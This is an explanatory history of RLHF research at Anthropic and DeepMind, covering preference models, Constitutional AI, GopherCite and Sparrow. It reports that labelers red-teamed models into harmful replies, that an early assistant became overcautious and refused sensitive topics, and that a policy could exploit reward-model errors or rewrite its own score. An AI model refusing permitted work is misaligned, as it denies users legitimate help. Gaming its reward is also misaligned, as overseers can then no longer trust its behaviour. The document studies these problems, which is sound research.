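- An honest one gives accurate information, is right about 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 80 percent sure, and doesn't pretend to have abilities it lacks.
- A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory text and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb.

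They chose these words partly because they are easy to remember, and acknowledged that the aims can conflict and that people in different cultures disagree about what is harmful.

Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text in front of each user's message so that a base model would continue in the same manner. They tested seven models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 200 pairs of responses they had written, and counted how often each model gave the better response the higher score.

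The prompt improved the results, especially for larger models. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but prompted models often avoided harmful behavior anyway. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but less with it. On a test of writing Python code, the prompt made the small models worse and the two largest slightly better.

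Contractors also chatted with two models at a time and chose the more helpful and honest reply, making about 6,000 comparisons. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues suspected that the two largest models did differ in quality, but that the contractors, who had only brief instructions and a reason to work quickly, could not tell.

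A long prompt takes up much of the text that a model can read at once. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt doesn't solve this, as a small example shows. If a model reads the numbers 1 to 63, it expects 64 next. If engineers fine-tune it on that list, it learns that texts tend to look like the list, and a new text will probably start at 1. The researchers instead trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it. They called this context distillation, and minimized

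KL divergence between p₀(X | C) and p(X)

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the copy. The copy was nearly as good, and contractors preferred the model with the full prompt to it only about 53 percent of the time.

### Imitation against preference

Askell and colleagues expected prompting to reach a limit because a prompted model imitates the kind of text it has seen. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight, since a human assistant could. They therefore asked when it is worth training a model on the difference between good and bad answers instead of on good answers alone. Anthropic calls a model trained to tell them apart a preference model, which is another name for a reward model.

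They compared the two kinds of training on nine tasks. In three, the answers could be ranked from worse to better, as with OpenAI's Reddit summaries. In the other six, which included checking whether code passes its tests, an answer was either right or wrong. On the ranked tasks, reward models were much better than imitation and improved faster with size. On the right-or-wrong tasks there was little difference.

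This supports using comparisons for work like writing, where quality varies by degree. But the tests only measured how well a model could recognize the better of two answers, and the researchers did no reinforcement learning. They expected that training a policy against a better judge would improve its answers in roughly the same proportion, and left testing this for their next project.

Human comparisons are expensive, so they also looked for free ones. They trained reward models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit, and on Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reversed as vandalism, before training them on the task itself. This helped most when the task had few comparisons, such as 500 or 5,000.

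### Learning from conversations

In April 2022 Anthropic described its full RLHF assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). To collect comparisons, Anthropic had people talk to the model. At each turn the labeler picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

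Labelers did one of two jobs. For helpfulness, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, which is called red-teaming. They might ask for help with a bank robbery, for instance, and then choose the *more* harmful response. In the red-teaming comparisons, the reward model learned to give the other response the higher score.

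| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n, usually with 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The researchers managed labelers much more loosely than OpenAI did. They recruited in the United States through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. They gave few definitions and let people decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They checked how well people wrote rather than which responses they chose, on the theory that interesting conversationalists would also be good judges. Researchers and labelers later agreed on only about 63 percent of a sample of comparisons, compared with 77 percent in OpenAI's test on Reddit summaries. The researchers told labelers that lying isn't helpful, but labelers often preferred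 responses with web links that didn't work.

The training was also simpler than InstructGPT's. It started from the context-distilled model and had no stage in which the model imitated labelers' answers. The largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for InstructGPT. The KL penalty was 0.001 times a divergence that was usually below 100, so it usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

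### Weekly updates

A reward model is least reliable for very good answers, because its training data contains few of them. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the best policy they could, had labelers talk to it and compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They kept several versions running at once, because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied and they wanted a wide range to compare.

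The weekly cycle was a compromise between the GPT-2 team's live labeling and the Reddit team's large batches. It kept the comparisons fairly recent, and nobody had to synchronize labeling with training.

To check that the fresh data helped, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the context-distilled model's responses, and the other used equal parts from all three sources in the table. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain the difference, but better labeling might, since the pool of labelers changed over the project and may have improved.

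Bai and colleagues also measured overoptimization. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other model did. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization.

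Anthropic's researchers noticed that reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started as. When training moves the policy a small distance s, the reward rises in proportion to s, because the starting model was not trained for this reward, while the KL divergence grows with s². Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence. Later that year, Gao and colleagues used the same square root in their formulas for overoptimization, adding a term that bends the line downward.

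### Helpful or harmless

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted more than the researchers had expected. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the harmlessness ones, and vice versa. When someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful response is usually the more harmful one.

An early version of the assistant became useless on any sensitive subject, and it recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Replies like "I can't answer that" are easy to learn and score almost perfectly on harmful requests, so the policy soon reached the top of the harmlessness scale while it still had a lot to learn about being helpful.

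The researchers wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". But in red-teaming conversations, labelers had always picked the worse response, which led each conversation further into bad behavior. The reward model's training data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but almost no skillful replies to harmful requests. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem, and the researchers advised others to have labelers choose the better response.

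The conflict was milder in large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for the smallest reward model and by 1.5 percent for the largest. Large models seem better at distinguishing between kinds of request.

### Little or no loss of ability

OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests. Anthropic's small models also got worse, but RLHF improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on six of seven tests of knowledge and reasoning when the prompt had no worked examples. With examples, they did about as well as before RLHF. RLHF also modestly improved the largest models at programming, although the feedback contained hardly any code. Putting a few coding examples in the prompt of a model without RLHF worked slightly better.

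Model size alone can't explain the difference from OpenAI, because scores fell even for OpenAI's largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Anthropic may have avoided some of the decline by skipping the stage of imitating labelers' answers, which had caused part of it at OpenAI. Nobody tested this explanation, and the two companies mostly used different benchmarks.

The researchers also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations, and labelers preferred the assistant's responses to the writers' about 57 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against giving this result much weight, since many of the writers' questions were easy. When they questioned the assistant themselves, it wrote that five is greater than seven. When they objected, it gave a muddled argument about "relative magnitude" that ended by calling five the smaller number.

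### Knowledge from papers and from people

Anthropic could have taken most of its method from published work. Bai and colleagues say they followed the approach OpenAI used for its 2020 Reddit summaries. OpenAI had published that procedure in detail, along with its comparison data, which Anthropic used to test its own reward models. PPO had been public since 2017, and the GPT-2 paper described what had gone wrong with the live labeling system.

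The list of contributions at the end of Anthropic's paper suggests that the newcomers did much of the work. Kaplan conceived and led the project, Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the reinforcement learning software, including PPO. None of the four is an author of an OpenAI paper on human feedback. Amodei advised the project and led the effort to build and test the reinforcement learning system, Brown led the engineering, and Askell worked on the labelers' interface and the quality of the data. The group wrote that it did "not have much experience" applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and that such training depends on many tricks that people find only by experiment.

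This is good evidence that the founders did not bring a finished method with them. They did bring experience that is harder to get from a paper. They knew how to train a very large language model, which few organizations could do in 2021. Amodei and Brown had seen RLHF fail and then work, and were confident enough in it to make it one of the new company's first projects. Askell had contributed to InstructGPT more than a year before OpenAI published the paper. The two groups also stayed in touch, and Christiano, Leike, Wu and Jacob Hilton commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper. Anthropic's work is therefore only partly independent evidence that others would have arrived at RLHF.

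### Constitutional AI

The trouble with harmlessness led Anthropic to replace part of the human feedback. Its paper *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, describes a method that uses a short list of written principles, the "constitution", in place of people's judgments about harm.

1. Engineers train a helpful assistant by RLHF, using only human comparisons about helpfulness.
2. The assistant answers harmful requests, criticizes each answer in light of one of the principles and rewrites it. Engineers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
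3. The new model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a language model picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices, mixed with the human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

People still supply the judgments about helpfulness. Anthropic's researchers wanted to learn whether AI systems can help supervise other AI systems, and to build an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question. They also hoped that written principles would make the assistant's aims easier to inspect and let them change those aims without collecting new labels. Arguing for transparency, Amodei told Fortune that the only justification for an answer from a model trained on ratings is that it reflects the average of what many people said. He also showed a clip in which an RLHF model failed to make sense of the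 question about eating socks that OpenAI had put to InstructGPT, while a model trained on a constitution recognized the joke, though an example chosen by the company is weak evidence.

### The assistant that Anthropic kept back

Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early version of its assistant, Claude, in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He said on a podcast, as reported by NDTV, that the company did not release it because it feared setting off an "arms race" that would leave too little time to make such systems safe.

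The assistant existed by April 2022, when Bai and colleagues published conversations with their 52-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT was released more than seven months later. In one conversation, a researcher asks for help with a software bug. In another, the model drafts a job offer and, when asked, adds a joke. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, dates the first Claude to spring 2022.

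Anthropic's motive for waiting is harder to establish. *Core Views* says that Anthropic chose to use the model for safety research first and did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. This fits Amodei's later account and the research focus that the founders announced in 2020. But this explanation also suits the reputation for caution that Anthropic has since built, and a young company with no product may have had practical reasons to wait. The decision does not show that Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, since OpenAI's own staff did not expect ChatGPT's success.

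The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* describes Anthropic's closed beta test of Claude. Anthropic released two versions of Claude on March 14, 2023, according to Willison (2023).

### Leike and Schulman

Two more people who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI moved to Anthropic in 2024. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May, within hours of Ilya Sutskever (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). He cited safety concerns and joined Anthropic the same month. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes his plan to work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research". Weak-to-strong generalization means using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, as people would have to do with a system more capable than they are. With Leike's move, three of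 the 2017 paper's six authors had gone to Anthropic.

Leike's role there may have changed since. In September 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Evan Hubinger as the alignment science lead.

Schulman, who had led the team behind ChatGPT, joined Anthropic in August 2024 but stayed only about six months. The forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* records his next move, to Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He was its chief scientist in September 2026, when he appeared on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

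## DeepMind: GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind had worked on learning from human feedback for as long as OpenAI had. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there, and DeepMind researchers led the 2018 follow-up to that paper's experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, which added demonstrations. In November 2018 Jan Leike and others at DeepMind set out a long-term research program in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling".

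### The 2018 program

Leike and colleagues wanted agents that act as their user intends. They considered one agent and one user, and left open whose preferences should count when people disagree. In their plan, a reward model would learn from the user's feedback what to achieve, and reinforcement learning would train the agent to achieve it.

Engineers could then check whether the reward model had captured the user's wishes separately from whether the policy followed the reward model, and could switch to a better learning algorithm without collecting new feedback. The user would also only have to judge results, just as someone can see that a program has won a game of Go without knowing which moves won it.

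The plan assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is easier than producing it. In support of the first assumption, Leike and colleagues pointed out that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They noted that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. If the user also asks for an explanation, judging usually becomes the easier task again.

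They expected five main difficulties:

- People might not be able to supply enough feedback at a reasonable cost.
- The reward model might be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data.
- The policy might exploit errors in the reward model, or interfere with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World, for example, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so a policy could in theory write itself a higher score.
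- Some mistakes are too costly to make even once during training, such as a cooking robot's use of a poisonous ingredient.
- The policy might fail to learn the right behavior even from a correct reward.

Leike and colleagues thought the greatest weakness of the approach might be that the agent could exploit errors in the reward model. For tasks that people cannot judge unaided, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which trained assistants help the user judge the results.

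### Irving's move and the turn to language

Leike later left for OpenAI, while Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Irving had joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and spent two years there, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), which puts the move at around 2019. Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, according to *Why I joined AISI*, which Irving wrote after moving to the British government's AI institute. A May 2022 recruitment post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, described the team's task as making very capable agents do what people want even when people find it hard to know what that is. The team wanted to remove factual errors and subtle biases that people would normally miss.

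By then DeepMind had its own large language model, Gopher, which it announced in December 2021 (DeepMind, 2021). It had 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. Irving and Nat McAleese supervised the project that turned Gopher into GopherCite, and were two of the three supervisors of Sparrow.

### GopherCite: answers with a quotation

WebGPT included references in its answers so that labelers could check its claims. Three months later, in March 2022, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained Gopher to back each answer with a single passage copied word for word from a web page (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*).

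The model writes in a fixed format, with markers around the claim, the page title and the quotation. Once it starts the quotation, the software allows only text that continues an exact passage from the pages the model has received. Irving wrote the prototype of this constraint. Without it, the fine-tuned model quoted perfectly only about 75 percent of the time.

The constraint guarantees that the quoted words are on the page, but not that the answer came from them. The model writes its claim first and then the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation reflects why the model made the claim.

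WebGPT wrote its own searches and followed links. GopherCite simply sent the user's question to Google and read long extracts from the results. Its training also needed no human-written answers:

1. The researchers put a few worked examples in Gopher's prompt and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Contractors picked out the good ones, and the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 of them. They stopped after only 60 training steps to keep the model close to the original.
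2. Contractors compared pairs of answers. They marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that it was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred. The researchers used only contractors who agreed with them on at least 85 percent of a set of test comparisons.
3. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. It learned to predict the preferred answer, and also whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Like the contractors, it saw the quotation but not the rest of the page.

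They repeated the cycle four times for short answers and twice more for longer ones.

### Three uses for one reward model

GopherCite used its reward model to choose answers, train the policy and decide when not to answer. It wrote up to 64 answers from different search results and chose the one with the highest reward model score, a method called best-of-n. The researchers trained the policy with A2C, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments, and added a KL penalty. If the best answer scored below a set minimum, the system replied "I don't know".

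The table shows how often contractors rated an answer both plausible and supported. The short questions came from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The explanations came from the Reddit forum that WebGPT also used.

| Method | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
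| Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 75% (n = 64) | 67% (n = 16) |

On the short questions, the best system came close to the dataset's own answers and passages, which scored 84 percent. It fell further short on the explanations, where contractors preferred its answers to popular Reddit answers with links 43 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning helped when the system gave a single answer. When the system chose from many answers, reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on the explanations but worse on the short questions, scoring 75 percent against 80. The test had only 115 short questions, so that gap is six questions and may be chance. But the WebGPT team had seen a similar result, and Menick and colleagues suggested the same cause, that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. They had also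 trained the policy mostly on questions that call for explanations.

The system's answers were much better when it could decline some questions. When it answered only the 70 percent of questions on which its answers scored highest, more than 90 percent of its short answers and more than 80 percent of its explanations were plausible and supported. The reward model's scores identified weak answers better than the probabilities the language model assigned to them.

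### Supported but false

Contractors' ratings were a poor guide to truth on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. They rated 59 percent of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported. When contractors judged the same answers without the quotations, and with correct answers for comparison, they found only 22 percent both true and informative. Gopher had scored 21 percent before this training. WebGPT had scored 54 percent on this measure, though with a different grading procedure.

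GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The contractors' comments suggested they knew these claims were not literally true. Their instructions were not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. But the training data had not included jokes or fiction, so the researchers' quality checks had not exposed this kind of mistake.

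Menick and colleagues saw a deeper problem in the format. Hardly anyone writes a web page to say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model with the true answer has nothing to quote. The method can work when such a page exists, as when GopherCite correctly said that people use all of their brain and quoted an article debunking the 10 percent myth.

Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, you would have to list every president's occupations. A quotation can also be accurate but one-sided, such as one from a single study whose result nobody could repeat. The researchers suggested training a second system to look for quotations against the claim, a form of the debate method Irving had proposed at OpenAI.

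### Sparrow: one rule at a time

GopherCite could not handle follow-up questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described Sparrow, which could hold a conversation and search Google when it needed evidence. They built it from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher.

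Anthropic had its labelers try to provoke any kind of harmful reply and trained a single reward model on all their choices. Glaese and colleagues instead divided good behavior into 23 short rules, including prohibitions on threats, financial advice, and claims to have feelings or opinions. They drew the rules from earlier research on harmful language and consulted a lawyer about those on legal, medical and financial advice. They did not claim the list was complete.

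Raters did two jobs. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several continuations. Typically two of four options relied on a web search, so the choices also taught the model when to search. In the other job, each rater received a single rule, tried to trick the model into breaking it, and then said whether it had done so.

The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on these judgments. A preference model scored replies, as in other RLHF projects. A rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. Its input included both the conversation and the text of the rule, so one model could handle all 23 rules.

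For each reply, Sparrow wrote four candidates without searching and four from search results, then showed the one with the highest combined score:

score = e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the candidate reply's preference score, a is the average preference score, and each f is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The first part measures how popular the reply is likely to be, and the second averages f over the rules.

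This average penalizes a single violation only lightly. For example, a reply might score 1 point above average for preference, have only a 10 percent chance of following one rule and be certain to follow the other 22. The preference part is then 0.73 and the rule part is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90, so the reply scores 0.66. A reply of average popularity that is certain to follow every rule scores only 0.50. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that developers can later change how they weigh the separate rules without collecting new judgments.

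DeepMind also trained Sparrow with A2C, again with a KL penalty. The reward combined the preference score with the average rule score. Some of the training conversations were self-play, in which Sparrow wrote the user's messages as well as its own. Others started from Reddit questions, raters' attempts to trick Sparrow, or hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. Training on preferences alone made replies much more popular but also increased rule violations. Adding the rule model and the hostile conversations reduced them.

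### How often Sparrow broke the rules

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. The original Chinchilla model, guided only by a prompt, broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). The test covered 18 of the 23 rules.

The 8 percent is an average, and training did not help with five of the rules, which covered stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against groups, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. Sparrow could also find convincing web pages to support medical advice or a stereotype. Many of the raters who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke them.

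To test whether separate rules helped, the researchers collected about a thousand conversations with the original model. Raters tried to make the model break one specific rule in half of the conversations and a general rule against harmful statements in the other half. The instructions for the general rule listed the specific rules as examples. Raters with a specific rule were better at finding violations of it, especially ones that people rarely think of, such as giving financial advice. Raters also agreed more often about whether the model had broken a specific rule, with agreement of 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

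Specific rules also needed less data. A rule model trained on half the conversations detected violations better than a general classifier trained on all of them. But raters with the general rule found at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered, so a general rule is still useful for finding gaps.

### Evidence and correctness

When Sparrow gave evidence for its answer to a factual question, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 percent of the time. The prompted Chinchilla model reached 61 percent when it had to search every time. Sparrow's choice of whether to give evidence matched the raters' judgment about 90 percent of the time. When raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, they changed their minds about half the time after reading its reply.

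GopherCite had shown that an answer can be supported by evidence and still be false, so some of the researchers checked 100 of Sparrow's conversations. They rated about 80 percent of its factual replies as true or mostly true. The raters in these conversations had asked ordinary questions, and Glaese and colleagues wrote that it is not hard to find cases where Sparrow is wrong. Sparrow also used only one short extract per reply and often copied it.

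### Fewer violations, more bias

Sparrow became better at following rules but also more biased. Both can happen because each rule applies to a single conversation, while some biases appear only across many. For example, Sparrow could obey its rule against stereotypes and still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists.

The researchers measured bias with questions that a model can answer by following a stereotype or going against it. A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, −1 that it always goes against it, and 0 that it is balanced. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10 on the Winogender test. On questions from the BBQ test that give too little information to answer, where the correct reply is "I don't know", the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories, including age and disability.

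Much of the increase in bias scores on BBQ seems to have come from Sparrow answering more often instead of declining. If people prefer replies that answer the question, training on their preferences can teach a model to guess, and its guesses tend to follow stereotypes. The scores are still close to 0. But InstructGPT's training had not reduced bias either, and the Sparrow result suggests that more rules would not solve the problem by themselves.

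### Conversation as a way to supervise AI

DeepMind's researchers chose conversation partly because they expected to need it for supervising AI systems. Glaese and colleagues illustrated this with an exchange in which a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind, "like you". Sparrow replied that it could not feel love and was "clearly not a male". One author thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had not, and the first agreed that the conversation was good. A third then noticed Sparrow should have said it had no gender.

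Judging one short exchange took several people and several corrections. The researchers thought that capable AI systems could eventually offer such corrections, as in debate and recursive reward modeling. They acknowledged that early tests of whether AI-written arguments help people judge better had mixed results.

### DeepMind's systems and OpenAI's

| | WebGPT | InstructGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
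|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters | GPT-3, up to 175 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
| Human feedback | Demonstrations; comparisons of two answers | Demonstrations; rankings of four to nine answers | Good answers picked from the model's own; comparisons of two answers; ratings of support | Choices among several replies; ratings of support; judgments on single rules |
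| Reinforcement learning | Tried, but the best system used best-of-64 without it | PPO | A2C; best on explanations, not on short questions | A2C, combined with best-of-8 |
| Release | Research only; its successor became ChatGPT | Default in OpenAI's API from January 2022, in versions trained without reinforcement learning | Research only | Research only |

The methods have much in common, but DeepMind relied less on people to write answers and asked them more specific questions about the answers they judged. The clearest difference, in the last row, is that OpenAI had a product its alignment researchers could improve, whereas DeepMind's chatbot never became a product.

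### Why Sparrow stayed in the laboratory

Irving said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind was holding Sparrow back because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about business uses, he said that DeepMind was "not close to there". DeepMind described Sparrow as a proof of concept in its announcement, and wrote in the paper that the rules needed substantial work before anyone used them in the real world. Irving also thought that DeepMind's researchers should not decide the rules alone.

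DeepMind's plans changed after ChatGPT's success. In January 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that the company was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow that year. TIME attributed the delay in releasing Sparrow to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Sparrow could already cite sources in September 2022, so this was probably not the whole explanation. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) still reported that a wider release would come that year.

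More generally, Hassabis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that made-up answers don't matter much in an entertainment chatbot but do in one that gives medical advice, and that nobody can test a learning system completely (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). Google had also held back its other chatbots. In *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*, The Decoder reported that Google attributed this to security concerns, but suggested that other reasons might have played a part.

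### Bard and Gemini

Google released the chatbot Bard in March 2023. It ran on LaMDA, a language model from researchers at Google rather than DeepMind. LaMDA's developers had already written safety objectives and collected ratings for each one. According to Glaese and colleagues, the developers had trained the published version with supervised learning and ranking, without reinforcement learning. Rules and web searches in Google's later products could therefore have come from LaMDA as easily as from Sparrow.

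Hassabis told NZZ that Google's rival to ChatGPT should be able to quote its sources, as GopherCite and Sparrow did. His remark shows that the aim of quoting sources remained, but not that Google reused the earlier systems' method.

Sparrow's link to Gemini, the model family that replaced Bard's earlier models, is organizational. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, and the combined laboratory built Gemini. Google trained Gemini with RLHF, but nearly every major developer was using RLHF by then, so this is weak evidence that Sparrow in particular influenced it.

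Safety work on a product also differed from research. Glaese and colleagues had expected to need a new design for their rule model if the list grew to hundreds or thousands of rules. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, later told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the hard part of the work on Gemini was putting ideas into practice, because a safety feature has to fit with hundreds of other constraints, and changing one can affect the others unpredictably.

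## Who led the work and how they justified it as alignment research

A small group did most of OpenAI's work on human feedback, and several members kept working on the method as the group's leaders moved to other laboratories. The table covers the company's six main papers. The last column lists only people who worked on at least two of them.

| Paper | Who led the work | Recurring authors |
|---|---|---|
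| Atari games and robots, 2017 | Christiano | Amodei, Brown, Christiano, Leike |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Irving | Amodei, Brown, Christiano, Radford, Stiennon, Wu, Ziegler |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Christiano | Amodei, Christiano, Lowe, Ouyang, Radford, Stiennon, Wu, Ziegler |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Christiano, then Leike | Christiano, Leike, Lowe, Ouyang, Stiennon, Wu, Ziegler |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Schulman, Nakano, Hilton and Balaji | Hilton, Xu Jiang, Ouyang, Schulman, Wu |
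| InstructGPT, 2022 | Lowe and Leike | Christiano, Hilton, Xu Jiang, Leike, Lowe, Ouyang, Schulman, Wu |

Christiano and Jeff Wu each worked on five of the six papers, and Long Ouyang on four. Christiano led the first experiments, with Amodei as his manager. In 2018 Irving built a larger team to work on language models, and Christiano took it over after Irving left for DeepMind. Jan Leike succeeded Christiano at the start of 2021. Ryan Lowe led the separate team that applied the method to OpenAI's products.

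Author order does not reliably show who led a paper. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, randomized the order of their first four names and identified Christiano as the team lead in a footnote.

### Who was working on safety

Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Leike had all published arguments about AI safety by the end of 2018. Their 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling dealt with supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. These papers are better evidence of the four researchers' motives than anything they said after ChatGPT's release, because OpenAI did not start selling access to its models until 2020.

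Christiano was the most explicit about his fears. In 2021, on Daniel Filan's podcast, he estimated that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation. He compared a bad outcome to a world with ten bad employees for every living person. Those employees would do nearly all the important thinking and run most of the armies, so people could not simply fire them.

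Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recalls in his 2026 essay *What just happened?* a talk Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019. Leike argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, might be only about six years away. Amodei thought of current models as practice for AGI. He told the journalist Karen Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties and tried to handle those well first.

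Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the plan to build larger language models for safety research, while Irving supported it. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, which contradicts Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby quotes Irving as recalling that the team struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

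John Schulman's motives are less clear. He helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 but worked mainly on reinforcement learning. In 2023 Christiano said Schulman wanted to make useful things and turned to language models because GPT-3 had succeeded. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, replied that Schulman also had a safety motive.

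Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and remembers Schulman arguing that WebGPT counted as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Ngo thinks this argument helped bring in researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Wu and William Saunders. Schulman did not mention alignment when he described WebGPT's origins on the podcast Talk RL. But when he left for Anthropic in 2024, he said he wanted to focus more on alignment. He seems to have taken safety seriously without choosing his projects mainly for that reason.

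Alec Radford came to the work from language modeling. According to Ngo, GPT-1 was mainly Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project. Radford helped Christiano with the first language prototype in 2017 and co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers. His involvement shows that the safety researchers needed somebody who knew how to train language models, but it doesn't explain why he chose to help them.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

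In March 2017, three months before the first human-feedback paper, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker that gave away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, began overseeing the company's safety and governance work.

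OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general funding and a partnership instead. It expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research it would fund. It reasoned that if powerful AI came within 20 years, a laboratory building it would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

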